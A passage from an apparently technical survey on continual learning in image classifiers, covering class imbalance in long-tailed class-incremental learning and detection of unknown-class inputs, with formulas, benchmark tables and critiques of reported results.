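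Replay and elastic weight consolidation normally train on correct labels, so a wrong prediction does not become the next training target. The collapse of Tent or CoTTA is therefore weak evidence about them. Success in adaptation is equally weak evidence that a method can learn a new class. The results on stream length are more relevant to other continual learners, because errors can also build up slowly from task to task, and a method that stays reliable for ten tasks could still fail after a hundred.

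A system could combine the two settings by learning labelled classes in stages and adapting to its surroundings in between. Its data stream could then include animals it had not yet learned. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the classes are the same in training and use. If the system had not yet learned giraffes and rated "horse" as the most likely class for one, entropy minimisation would make it more confident in that answer.

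## What does class imbalance do to a continual learner?

A learner trained on imbalanced labelled data has no unbiased copy of its parameters to restore, whereas a model that adapts during use can recover by returning to its original parameters.

### Two imbalances in one classifier

A long-tailed sequence combines two imbalances, as Jiangpeng He (2024) explains in *Gradient Reweighting*. Within a task, common classes have far more images than rare ones. Between tasks, each new class has far more images than the buffer holds for an old one. This second imbalance occurs even in Split CIFAR-100, where all classes start with the same number of images.

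Both affect the last layer of the classifier in the same way. This layer has a weight vector $w_j$ for each class $j$ and gives an image with features $\phi$ the score $w_j\cdot\phi$. Each training image changes the vector by

$$\Delta w_j=\begin{cases}\eta\,(1-p_j)\,\phi & \text{if the image belongs to class } j,\\ -\eta\,p_j\,\phi & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gave to class $j$ and $\eta$ is the step size. A class's own images pull its vector towards their features, and all other images push it away from theirs.

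For example, a learner on the last task of balanced Split CIFAR-100 might have 500 images of each new class and 20 stored images of each old one. A batch of 128 then has about nine images of each new class, but ten batches together have only about four of each old class. Training lowers the old classes' scores in every batch and rarely raises them. The same happens to a rare class within its own task. If it has 5 images and a common class has 500, the common class appears a hundred times as often.

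Common and new classes therefore tend to get longer weight vectors. A longer vector gives a higher score at the same angle to the features, so the classifier favours those classes. Jiangpeng He measured the vectors after ten long-tailed tasks and found that plain training left their lengths uneven within and between tasks. BiC and WA, two established corrections applied after training, evened out the differences between tasks but not those within them.

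Some of this bias is correct for the training data. A well-fitted classifier combines how well an image matches a class with how common the class is, $P(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$. If an image matches a rare class ten times better than a class with a hundred times as many training images, the classifier should still prefer the common class by ten to one. On a balanced test, where both classes are equally common, that preference is wrong.

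A learner can also forget common classes more than rare ones. With 20 stored images per class, a class with 500 images loses 96% of its data once its task ends, while a class with 5 images loses none. Jiangpeng He observed that common classes usually lose more accuracy. Part of this may be a floor effect, since a rare class that the learner never recognised well has little accuracy to lose.

Counting images does not explain everything. Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, compared old classes that had equal numbers of training and stored images. The earlier a class had appeared, the fewer of its test images the learner recognised, although it was more often right when it did predict that class. Their explanation is that older classes have gone longer without a large supply of their own images. They track this with a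 running total for each class,

$$Q_k[N]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\lambda^{N-n}a_k[n],$$

where $a_k[n]$ is $+1$ if the image at step $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $-1$ otherwise, and $\lambda$, just below 1, makes old images count less. Their loss weakens the downward push on classes with a low total. On balanced ImageNet-100 with ten tasks, it raised the final accuracy of the replay method iCaRL from 24.4% to 32.8%. On CIFAR-100, the gain was only 2 points.

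### Building a long-tailed sequence

Most long-tailed tests start from a balanced dataset and remove images. If $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest class, $C$ the number of classes and $\rho$ the imbalance ratio, class $c$ (counting from 0) keeps

$$n_c = n_{\max}\,\rho^{\,c/(C-1)}$$

images. For CIFAR-100 with $\rho=0.01$, the classes shrink as follows.

| Class | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
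| Training images | 500 | 156 | 48 | 15 | 5 |

The training set has about 10,850 images instead of 50,000. The thirty rarest classes have fewer than 20 images each and about 300 in total, or 3% of the data. The test set stays balanced, so those classes account for 30% of the score.

*Long-Tailed Class Incremental Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced two ways to turn a long-tailed dataset into a sequence of tasks. In the ordered version, the classes arrive from the most common to the rarest. In the shuffled version, they arrive in random order, so each task mixes common and rare classes. In both, the first task has half of the classes and the later tasks divide the rest equally.

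In ordered CIFAR-100, the first task has about 9,900 images, or 91% of the total, compared with about half on average in the shuffled version. If five tasks follow the first in the ordered version, the last one has fewer than 60 images across its ten classes.

### How much of the loss is forgetting?

Liu, Hu and colleagues found that the accuracy of joint training on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.64% with balanced data to 36.94% with long-tailed data. Because joint training learns all classes at once, much of the loss in a long-tailed test is not due to forgetting. The long-tailed set is about a fifth the size of the balanced set, so part of the drop may come from having less data. Separating the effects of imbalance and size would require a balanced set of the same size as the long-tailed one, with about 108 images per class.

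The table gives average incremental accuracy for three replay methods trained from scratch, with five tasks after the first. The figures in brackets are the gains from a remedy that the next subsection describes. ImageNet-Subset has 100 ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and method | Balanced | Ordered | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, EEIL | 57.4 (+1.7) | 38.5 (+0.5) | 31.9 (+2.3) |
| CIFAR-100, LUCIR | 61.2 (+2.3) | 42.7 (+3.2) | 35.1 (+4.3) |
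| CIFAR-100, PODNet | 63.2 (+1.4) | 44.1 (+0.3) | 34.6 (+1.7) |
| ImageNet-Subset, EEIL | 53.8 (+3.6) | 50.7 (+0.7) | 42.9 (+6.4) |
| ImageNet-Subset, LUCIR | 67.2 (+1.6) | 52.9 (+1.3) | 45.8 (+6.3) |
| ImageNet-Subset, PODNet | 70.1 (+1.0) | 58.8 (+0.0) | 49.7 (+1.9) |

Every method did better in the ordered version than in the shuffled one. This is partly because the score averages over all stages, and in the ordered version the early stages test only the classes with the most training images. For the same reason, LUCIR's 42.7% does not mean that it beat joint training on all 100 classes.

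The two imbalances can also partly cancel out. In the ordered version, the old classes are the common ones, but the buffer keeps only 20 images of each, and the new classes have few images. With ten later tasks on ImageNet-Subset, EEIL scored higher on the ordered long-tailed data (50.6%) than on the balanced data (47.3%). Each new class in the balanced sequence has 1,300 images to compete with the 20 of each old class, while new classes late in the ordered sequence have between about 13 and 130.

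Liu, Hu and colleagues conclude that method rankings are less consistent on long-tailed data, because LUCIR beat PODNet on CIFAR-100 but lost to it on ImageNet-Subset. That reversal depends on the classifier. LUCIR had a clear lead on CIFAR-100 when it assigned each image to the class whose average features were nearest. With the ordinary trained classifier, as in the table, PODNet led in the ordered version, and the two methods scored within half a point of each other in the shuffled version. PODNet's lead on ImageNet-Subset was 4 to 6 points.

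Storing more images did not always help either. In the ordered version, LUCIR did worse with 10 stored images per class than with 5, then recovered with 20. Jiangpeng He points out that a larger buffer can be more uneven. With room for 50 images per class, a common class fills all 50 places while the rarest has only 5 images.

### Rebalancing in a second stage

The remedy of Liu, Hu and colleagues separates learning features from learning the classifier. In the first stage of each task, every image has the same chance of selection. The network learns its features mainly from the common classes, which have more variety to offer. In the second stage, every class has the same chance of selection, and the learner adjusts only the classifier. It also learns one scale factor $s_j$ for each class, so that the final score is

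$$\hat z_j=s_j\,z_j .$$

The old classes' weight vectors stay fixed during this stage, and the learner discards the scale factors before the next task. Both precautions keep the rebalanced classifier from interfering with later feature learning.

Retraining the whole classifier on balanced samples is a standard fix for long-tailed data, but without the fixed vectors and scale factors it can cause severe forgetting when tasks are learned in sequence. In the ordered CIFAR-100 test with ten later tasks, LUCIR scored 42.2% with no second stage, 45.7% with the full remedy, and 33.5% when the second stage left out the fixed vectors and scale factors. On the balanced dataset, the same retraining cut accuracy from 58.7% to 26.3%.

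The largest gain was 6.44 points, for EEIL on shuffled ImageNet-Subset, while PODNet gained almost nothing on the ordered version. The remedy also helped on balanced data, where the buffer alone creates an imbalance. On 100 classes from iNaturalist, a naturally long-tailed collection of wildlife photographs, it raised LUCIR's accuracy by about 1.5 points, from 32.3%.

### Steadier gradients and adjustable distillation

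Later methods try to prevent the bias during training instead of correcting it afterwards. Gradient reweighting, the method of Jiangpeng He, adds up the size of all past updates to each class's weight vector. If $\Phi_j$ is that total for class $j$, the learner multiplies the next update by

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\min_m \Phi_m}{\Phi_j}.$$

A class whose vector has moved ten times as much as the least-changed one is updated in steps a tenth as large. The method also uses distillation, which penalises changes from the outputs the model gave before the new task. It applies this penalty more strongly to classes that have lost more data. On shuffled ImageNet-Subset, split into ten equal tasks, the method averaged 45.1%, compared with 40.0% for the best rival. When half of the classes came first, its lead over LUCIR with the two-stage remedy was only about 2 points.

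Sakai and Hotta (2026), in *Dynamic Distillation and Gradient Consistency for Robust Long-Tailed Incremental Learning*, add two parts to gradient reweighting. Gradient consistency is meant to keep each update $g_t$ close to a running average $\bar g_{t-1}$ of earlier ones, so that a new task does not cause a sudden change of direction. The printed formula is

$$g'_t=g_t+0.1\,(g_t-\bar g_{t-1}),$$

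which would push the update further from the average. The plus sign is probably a misprint, since their plot shows much smaller jumps between tasks than with gradient reweighting alone.

The other part sets the strength of distillation. Its weight is the product of a term that grows during each task and the normalised entropy of the class sizes seen so far:

$$\lambda=\sigma\!\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)\cdot\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_k\log p_k}{\log K}\right).$$

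Here $t$ is the current pass over the data, $T$ the number of passes, $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, $K$ the number of classes so far and $p_k$ the share of images in class $k$. The entropy term is 1 when all classes are the same size and falls as their sizes become more uneven. A lower value weakens the pull towards old outputs that common classes dominate.

The networks were small and trained from scratch, with ResNet-32 used for CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18 for the larger images. The table gives accuracy after the last of ten equal tasks, with an imbalance ratio of 0.01 for CIFAR-100.

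| Dataset | Order | Gradient reweighting | With both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordered | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shuffled | 29.7 | 33.5 |
| ImageNet-Subset | Ordered | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| ImageNet-Subset | Shuffled | 34.2 | 36.6 |
| Food101 | Ordered | 33.5 | 34.7 |
| Food101 | Shuffled | 21.5 | 24.6 |

The gains are consistent here, but why the entropy term works is less clear. For the complete CIFAR-100 sequence with a ratio of 0.01, the normalised entropy is about 0.87, so the term reduces the distillation weight by at most 13%. In the ordered test, adding it to the time-based term raised accuracy from 30.1% to 33.6%, a large gain for such a small adjustment. Accuracy may be very sensitive to this weight, or some of the gain may be chance. The published tables don't include variation between runs. One baseline result also looks odd, because gradient reweighting scored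 29.7% with ten tasks and 34.1% with twenty in the shuffled CIFAR-100 test, although longer sequences are usually harder.

### Does a pretrained backbone solve the problem?

Five images are too few to learn a class's features from scratch, but they may be enough to distinguish the class using features that a backbone has already learned. Much recent work therefore starts from a frozen pretrained backbone.

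Analytic learners make a revealing test case because they calculate the classifier directly instead of training it in steps. If $Z$ holds the features of all images so far and $Y$ their labels, the weights are

$$W=(G+\tau I)^{-1}Z^{\top}Y,\qquad G=Z^{\top}Z,$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant that stabilises the calculation. $G$ and $Z^{\top}Y$ are both sums over images, so the learner can add each task's contribution and then delete the images. The result is the same as fitting all the data at once. Such a classifier does not forget, and any harm from uneven classes must have another cause.

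Class imbalance still greatly reduces accuracy. In *Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested an analytic learner called GACL on CIFAR-100 with features from DINO-v2, a vision transformer. GACL's final accuracy fell from 81.2% at an imbalance ratio of 0.1 to 48.8% at 0.01.

They trace the failure to the matrix $G$. Its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is large in directions where the features vary a lot, and the inverse multiplies each direction by $1/(\lambda_i+\tau)$. Rare classes contribute so little to $G$ that their directions have eigenvalues near zero. With $\tau=0.01$, the inverse multiplies those directions, and any noise in them, by up to 100. A larger $\tau$ would reduce the noise but also weaken the directions that common classes need.

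Their correction adds artificial features to $G$. It mixes the features $z_i$ and $z_j$ of two images from the same class and rescales the result to length 1:

$$\tilde z=\frac{\gamma z_i+(1-\gamma)z_j}{\lVert\gamma z_i+(1-\gamma)z_j\rVert}.$$

The random weight $\gamma$ is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for rare classes, but is more often near 0 or 1 for common classes, which keeps the mixture close to a real image. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100 with two backbones. AnaCP is an analytic learner that also spreads the classes apart, AIR gives rare classes more weight in the calculation, and SimpleCIL assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

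| Method | DINO-v2 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| GACL | 48.8 | 30.8 |
| GACL with spectral correction | 65.5 | 52.4 |
| AIR | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| AnaCP | 72.9 | 57.4 |
| AnaCP with spectral correction | 82.5 | 66.0 |
| SimpleCIL | 80.4 | 55.3 |

The correction clearly works, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker. Mixing two feature vectors adds no new direction by itself, because the result is a combination of the two. New directions could come only from the nonlinear projection that GACL and AnaCP apply to the features. AIR adds no artificial features, yet it nearly matched the corrected GACL with DINO-v2 and beat it by almost 13 points with MoCo-v3. Much of GACL's trouble may come from common classes outweighing rare ones in the sum.

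SimpleCIL's result supports that reading. SimpleCIL uses an average for each class, which doesn't depend on how many images the other classes have. An average of five images is imprecise, but it has no built-in bias towards common classes. With DINO-v2 features, SimpleCIL beat every uncorrected analytic learner in the table.

ViRN, from Dai, Tang and Chauhan (2025), in *ViRN*, describes each class by a mean and a covariance, and borrows from similar classes when there are too few images to estimate them well. A type of network called a variational autoencoder makes the first estimate. ViRN then finds the three most similar classes and mixes their statistics with those of the rare class $i$. The new mean is

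$$\mu_i'=\alpha_i\mu_i+(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j\omega_j\mu_j,\qquad \alpha_i=0.7+0.3\,\frac{n_i}{\bar n},$$

where $\omega_j$ gives closer neighbours more weight, $n_i$ is the size of the rare class and $\bar n$ the average size of its neighbours. A class with 5 images whose neighbours average 500 keeps about 70% of its own mean and takes 30% from theirs. This steadies the estimate, at the risk of making the class harder to tell from its neighbours.

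Dai and colleagues report that, at an imbalance ratio of 0.01, ViRN beat the competing method with the highest total by an average of 10.24 points over six datasets. Against the best competing method on each dataset, the average gain is about 4.9 points, most of it from one dataset of city sounds. On CIFAR-100 with a DINOv2 backbone, ViRN averaged 89.6%, 1.6 points above the best competing method. Borrowing from neighbours added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, but it raised accuracy on ESC-50, a dataset of environmental sounds, from 44.2% to 79.3%.

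On CIFAR-100, a reference model trained on the full balanced data scored 90.6%, so imbalance lowered ViRN's score by only about a point. *A Simple Efficiency Incremental Learning Framework via Vision-Language Model with Nonlinear Multi-Adapters* (2026) reports a loss of at most 7.06% when the ratio falls from 1 to 0.01. Both are far smaller than the 32 points that joint training from scratch lost in the 2022 experiments.

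Pretraining can therefore remove most of the harm from imbalance, if the classifier on top doesn't reintroduce it, as GACL's did with similar features. But the rare classes in these tests are rare only in the training sequence. CIFAR-100 contains familiar animals, plants and objects, and the backbone was probably pretrained on many pictures of them. A species or machine fault that was also rare in the pretraining data could be much harder to learn.

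Other methods give rare classes extra help. *Adaptive Adapter Routing for Long-Tailed Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) adds a separate pool of adapters for them and stores no old images. *Compensating Visual Insufficiency with Stratified Language Guidance for Long-Tail Class Incremental Learning* (2026) uses language to supplement the few images of these classes.

### Tasks of unequal size

The number of classes per task can also vary. *One Adapter for All* (2026) studies this variation alone, with the same number of images in every class. *Dual-Imbalance Continual Learning for Real-World Food Recognition* (Zhang and He, 2026) combines it with a long-tailed distribution of images across classes. Both imbalances can arise in an app that records meals, because people eat some dishes far more often than others, and users may log many new dishes in one month and hardly any in the next.

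In these tests, task sizes follow the same kind of decay as class sizes, and the tasks arrive in random order. With ten tasks and a task-size ratio of 0.01, the largest task has about 40% of all classes and the smallest has one. The ratio describes only the tasks, while the class sizes come from the food datasets, some of which reflect what particular groups of patients eat.

Their method, DIME, trains a small adapter for each task on a frozen ViT-B/16, pretrained on the large ImageNet-21K collection, and merges it with the adapter from earlier tasks. To counter the long tail, it adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to the class's score during training:

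$$\tilde z_y=z_y+\log\pi_y .$$

Common classes are given an advantage during training, so the network doesn't have to build one into its own scores. DIME merges the adapters by weighting each according to the number of classes it covers. If 90 classes are old and 10 are new, the new adapter gets a weight of one tenth. DIME also limits changes in the directions that matter most to the combined adapters.

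With a task-size ratio of 0.01, the method reached a final accuracy of 69.1% on VFN186-LT, a long-tailed set of food photographs, compared with 66.2% for the best rival. On Food101 it reached 77.0%, compared with 75.0%. On a related dataset, VFN186-Insulin, the complete method gained 2.6 points over a plain merge. The frequency adjustment, which is designed for rare classes, contributed 0.6 of those points, and better merging contributed the rest.

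Accuracy can rise when task sizes become more uneven. When the task-size ratio fell to 0.001, DIME's final accuracy rose slightly, to 69.3% on VFN186-LT and 78.1% on Food101. At that ratio, the largest task contains more than half of the classes, so the learner can train on most of them together, much as in joint training.

### Do the gains reach the rare classes?

To show which classes benefit, a study has to report accuracy separately for common, intermediate and rare classes, because a mean over all classes can't show this. For example, in long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 0.01, 35 classes have more than 100 training images. A learner that recognised those classes perfectly and missed all the others would score 35%, close to the 36.9% that joint training reached.

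Liu, Hu and colleagues plotted accuracy by class after the last task of the ordered CIFAR-100 sequence. Their second stage clearly raised the accuracy of LUCIR and EEIL on rare classes and lowered it by a smaller amount on common ones. EEIL's average incremental accuracy rose by only half a point in that test. The average left out most of the improvement because rare classes arrive last and so count in few of the evaluations being averaged.

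Sakai and Hotta report that gradient consistency adds about 3 points on the classes with the fewest images and causes no loss on those with more than 100. If the rarest group makes up about a third of the classes, as it often does, this adds only a point to the mean. Most of the full method's 3.8-point gain in the shuffled test would then have come from the middle group.

The spectral correction has the largest reported effect on rare classes. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues tested it with GACL on CIFAR-100, leaving 30% of the classes at full size and cutting the rest to five images each. Accuracy on five of the rare classes rose from 12.5% to 38.0%, while accuracy on five common classes stayed at about 95%. Those five rare classes were harder than most. If the common classes averaged 95%, the rare classes as a whole averaged about 29% before the correction, based on GACL's overall score of 48.8%,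 and about 53% after it. That gain is about as large as the one in the five-class sample.

Zhang and He group their results by task size rather than class size. On the dataset for people with type 2 diabetes, DIME scored 69.4% on large tasks and 73.1% on small ones, while TUNA, the strongest rival overall, scored 68.6% on large tasks and 37.8% on small ones. DIME evidently performs well on small tasks, but a large task can contain many rare dishes, so these figures don't show how well DIME recognises them.

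### Why the results cannot be ranked together

The main experiments differ in almost everything that affects the score.

| Work | Class sizes | Class order | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Hu and colleagues | Smooth decay to 0.01 | Ordered and shuffled, half first | ResNet, from scratch |
| Sakai and Hotta | Smooth decay to 0.01 | Ordered and shuffled, equal tasks or half first | ResNet, from scratch |
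| Tran, Nguyen and colleagues | Two sizes, ratio 0.01 | Shuffled, equal tasks | DINO-v2 or MoCo-v3, frozen |
| Dai and colleagues | Smooth decay to 0.01 | Common classes first | DINOv2 for images |
| Zhang and He | Long-tailed food data | Random, unequal tasks | ViT-B/16 with adapters |

Datasets with the same imbalance ratio can have different numbers of small classes. At a ratio of 0.01, only a few CIFAR-100 classes have as few as five images if class sizes decrease smoothly, but 70 of the 100 do if there are only two class sizes.

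Changing one condition can change how the methods rank. SimpleCIL beat AIR by more than 15 points with DINO-v2 but lost to it by 10 with MoCo-v3. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *TaE*, trained several networks from scratch on long-tailed CIFAR-100 and found that the imbalance ratio also affected the ranking. FOSTER finished slightly ahead of Dynamically Expandable Representation at a ratio of 0.05 (39.9% to 39.2%) but well behind it at 0.01 (15.2% to 22.9%).

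One comparison in the same paper may mix two protocols. It reports about 55% on CIFAR-100 for the paper's own method, TaE, and about 39% for LUCIR with the two-stage remedy, both supposedly at a ratio of 0.1 with no large first task. But LUCIR's two scores, 39.40 and 39.00, are identical to those that Liu, Hu and colleagues published for a ratio of 0.01 with half of the classes in the first task. If Li and colleagues copied them, LUCIR's scores come from data ten times as imbalanced as TaE's. At a ratio of 0.01, TaE averaged only 29.7%.

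## Can a continual learner recognise inputs from classes it has never learned?

In the imbalance tests, even the rarest class had a few training images. A learner in use will also meet classes for which it has had none, yet an ordinary classifier must still choose one of the classes it knows. It turns its raw score $z_c$ for each learned class $c$, called a logit, into a probability with the softmax formula:

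$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

These probabilities cover only the learned classes and always add up to 1, which leaves no room for "none of these".

A detector adds a second step, which computes a familiarity score $S(x)$ for the input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\eta$. If $S(x)\ge\eta$, the system keeps the classifier's answer. Otherwise, it rejects the input as unknown.

### Four familiarity scores

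Three common scores use only the logits. Maximum softmax probability is $\max_c p_c$, the probability of the classifier's answer. Maximum logit is $\max_c z_c$. Energy combines all the logits:

$$F(x)=\log\sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

Many papers put a minus sign in front of the energy, so familiar inputs have low values. Without the minus sign, as in this report, a higher value of any score means a more familiar input.

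Suppose the logits for cat, dog, cow and horse are 4, 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 65.7. The maximum softmax probability is $54.6/65.7\approx0.83$, the maximum logit is 4, and the energy is $\log 65.7\approx4.19$. The table compares these scores with those for two other sets of logits.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
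|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 4 | 4.19 |
| 1, −1, −2, −3 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0.49 | 4 | 4.71 |

In the second row, every logit is 3 lower than in the first. The other two scores fall, but the softmax probability doesn't change because it depends only on the differences between logits. In the third row, the image looks equally like a cat and a dog. The softmax probability drops as if the image were unfamiliar, although the network may just be unsure which of two familiar animals the image shows.

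Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features instead. For each class, the detector stores the average feature list $\mu_c$. It also stores a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which describes how much features normally vary around those averages. If $\phi(x)$ is the feature list of a new input, the score is

$$M(x)=\max_c\,-(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

This score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class, measured relative to the usual spread. If one feature normally has a variance of 4 and another 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds $4/4=1$ to the squared distance in the first feature and $4/0.25=16$ in the second.

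### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers usually compare detectors with two measures that don't require choosing a threshold. One of them, AUROC, is the probability that a random known-class input gets a higher familiarity score than a random unknown-class input. If three known inputs score 9, 6 and 4 and two unknown ones score 5 and 2, the known input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%.

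FPR95 is the share of unknown-class inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

Take a detector with an FPR95 of 80% and a test with 1,000 known-class and 100 unknown-class inputs.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Known-class inputs | 950 | 50 |
| Unknown-class inputs | 80 | 20 |

The detector rejects 70 inputs, of which only 20 are unknown, so its precision, the share of rejections that are correct, is 29%. With 1,000 unknown-class inputs instead of 100, it would reject 200 of them along with the same 50 known ones, and precision would rise to 80%. FPR95 would still be 80%, because it is the share of unknown inputs accepted at a threshold set using only the known ones. AUROC wouldn't change either, because it compares one known input with one unknown input at a time. Neither measure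 therefore shows what share of a system's rejections would be wrong, which depends on how often unknown classes turn up.

### OpenCIL

*OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of detectors on class-incremental learners. It combines four learners with fifteen detectors, and a later version appeared in *Pattern Recognition* (2026). Gupta and colleagues have since published another benchmark of detection in continual learning.

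The learners are iCaRL, BiC, WA and FOSTER, which expands the network for new classes. On CIFAR-100 they use a ResNet-32 and store 2,000 old images in total. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, they use a ResNet-18 and store 20,000. Both networks train from scratch. In the main comparison, each dataset arrives in ten equal tasks.

Nine of the detectors are post hoc, meaning they compute a score from the trained network without changing it. They include maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and energy. The other six fine-tune an extra classifier on top of the frozen features. The learner still uses its original classifier to predict classes, so neither kind of detector affects its accuracy.

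Unknown-class inputs come from six outside datasets for each benchmark. Miao and colleagues test the learner after every task and keep the ratio of known to unknown inputs fixed. After $t$ of $T$ tasks, they use

$$|X_t^{\text{unknown}}|=|X^{\text{unknown}}|\times\frac{t}{T}$$

images from each outside dataset. If the dataset has 10,000 images, the CIFAR-100 learner faces 1,000 of them after the first task and 10,000 after the last, the same as the number of known-class test images. The fixed ratio makes little difference to AUROC or FPR95, but it matters for average precision, which the benchmark also reports.

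The table gives averages over all stages and outside datasets. They include the fifteen detectors and a sixteenth that Miao and colleagues designed themselves.

| Learner | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-1K, AUROC | ImageNet-1K, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 70.3 | 83.9 | 65.9 | 90.3 |
| BiC | 69.2 | 81.9 | 69.4 | 88.8 |
| WA | 72.9 | 81.5 | 67.0 | 90.4 |
| FOSTER | 74.7 | 78.2 | 68.9 | 89.5 |

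These results are poor. On ImageNet-1K, a detector that accepts 95% of known-class images also accepts about 90% of unknown ones, compared with 95% for random guessing. In the earlier example, it would reject 50 known inputs and about 10 of the 100 unknown ones.

### Near and far unknown classes

Researchers divide unknown classes into near ones, which resemble the learned classes in meaning, and far ones, which are very different. For a learner that knows horses and cows, a donkey is near and a handwritten digit is far. The learners in OpenCIL often failed to reject even far classes. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 for plain energy. The learner is apparently iCaRL, since the averages match its results in the main comparison.

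| Outside dataset | Type | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | Near | 70.7 | 84.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet (varied objects) | Near | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Far | 86.6 | 62.4 |
| Places365 (scenes) | Far | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Far | 62.6 | 96.8 |
| Textures | Far | 56.2 | 92.9 |

The detector did best on one far dataset and worst on two others. On images of house numbers, its FPR95 was slightly worse than chance. Far datasets usually differ from the training data in style as well as in class, so even good results on a dataset such as MNIST may be partly due to the unusual look of the images.

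The labels also vary between papers. Some experimenters take their unknown inputs from classes in the same dataset that the learner will reach in later tasks. Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call these inputs "far", although they share the style of the known images and can be close in meaning. Under this protocol, the share of unknown test images also falls as the learner progresses. With CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, it drops from 80% after the first task to 20% after the fourth.

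### Why old classes look less familiar than unknown ones

Miao and colleagues found two biases that grew as the learner completed more tasks.

The learner's confidence was often lower for images from old classes than for images from outside datasets. A threshold high enough to reject the outside images would therefore reject many old-class images first.

The learner also assigned unknown images to the newest classes with much more confidence than to old ones. This fits the imbalance between tasks, which biases the classifier towards new classes. The same bias raises its confidence in a new class when an unknown image shares some of that class's features.

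ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, tracked the first bias through a five-task CIFAR-10 sequence with iCaRL. The average energy of the first task's test images fell from about 18, just after the learner trained on that task, to about 6 at the end of the sequence, while unknown images scored between 6 and 8. AUROC for the first task dropped by 35 points, although the learner still classified that task's images well. Replay had kept the correct class's logit above the others, but no part of the training kept the logits at their earlier level.

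### Bi-directional Energy Regularization

Miao and colleagues propose Bi-directional Energy Regularization (BER) to counter both biases. After each task, BER freezes the network and trains an extra classifier used only for detection. The next task starts from the original classifier, so the extra one can't interfere with later learning.

The extra classifier trains on the new images and the stored old ones with the loss

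$$\mathcal{L}=\ell+\alpha\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ addresses the false confidence that unknown images belong to new classes. No real unknown images are available in training, so BER makes substitutes by blending images $x_i$ and $x_j$ from two different new classes:

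$$\bar{x}=\beta x_i+(1-\beta)x_j,$$

with a random weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A blend of a rose and a tractor, for example, belongs to neither class. The loss asks for high energy scores on real images and low ones on blends:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,a-F(x))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,F(\bar{x})-b)^2\big].$$

The first part is zero once a real image scores at least $a$, and grows with any shortfall. The second is zero once a blend scores at most $b$, which is lower than $a$. (The signs in the printed formulas for the new and old classes contradict each other. The versions here follow the aim that Miao and colleagues describe.)

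The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$ raises the scores of old classes. It blends a new image $x$ with a stored old image $m$ and treats the result as a familiar image:

$$\bar{m}=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)m,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,a-F(\bar{m}))^2\big].$$

Blending is meant to add variety to the few stored images. But Miao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.002. If that is the blending weight, each blend is 99.8% old image and adds little variety, so the benefit must come from raising the scores of the stored images.

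BER never uses its stored old images to make substitute unknowns. These images tend to lie near the centres of their classes, so training the classifier to reject blends of them would shrink the region it accepts as familiar.

With iCaRL on CIFAR-100, plain energy had an average AUROC of 70.4%. The new-class term alone raised it to 72.6%, the old-class term alone to 71.9%, and both together to 74.2%. The separate gains sum to 3.7 points, close to the combined gain of 3.8, as expected if the two terms correct different errors.

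BER had the highest average AUROC for all four learners on both datasets. It beat plain energy by 0.6 to 3.8 points, but always beat the best existing detector by less than one point. FPR95 remained between 75% and 79% on CIFAR-100 and at about 87% on ImageNet-1K. For iCaRL on CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 83.7% to 78.9%, so in the example with 100 unknown inputs, the detector would catch 21 instead of 16.

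### Recalibrating each task's scores

ElAraby and colleagues address the loss of confidence in old classes without any further training. Their method, TOOD, computes a separate energy for each task's group of classes $C_t$ and adjusts it with the average $\mu_t$ that the task's own stored images now receive:

$$E_t(x)=\log\sum_{c\in C_t}e^{z_c},\qquad S(x)=\max_t\big(E_t(x)+\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_t\big).$$

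Here $\mu_{\text{new}}$ is the average for the newest task. The detector doesn't need a task label for each image, because it scores the image under every task and keeps the highest score.

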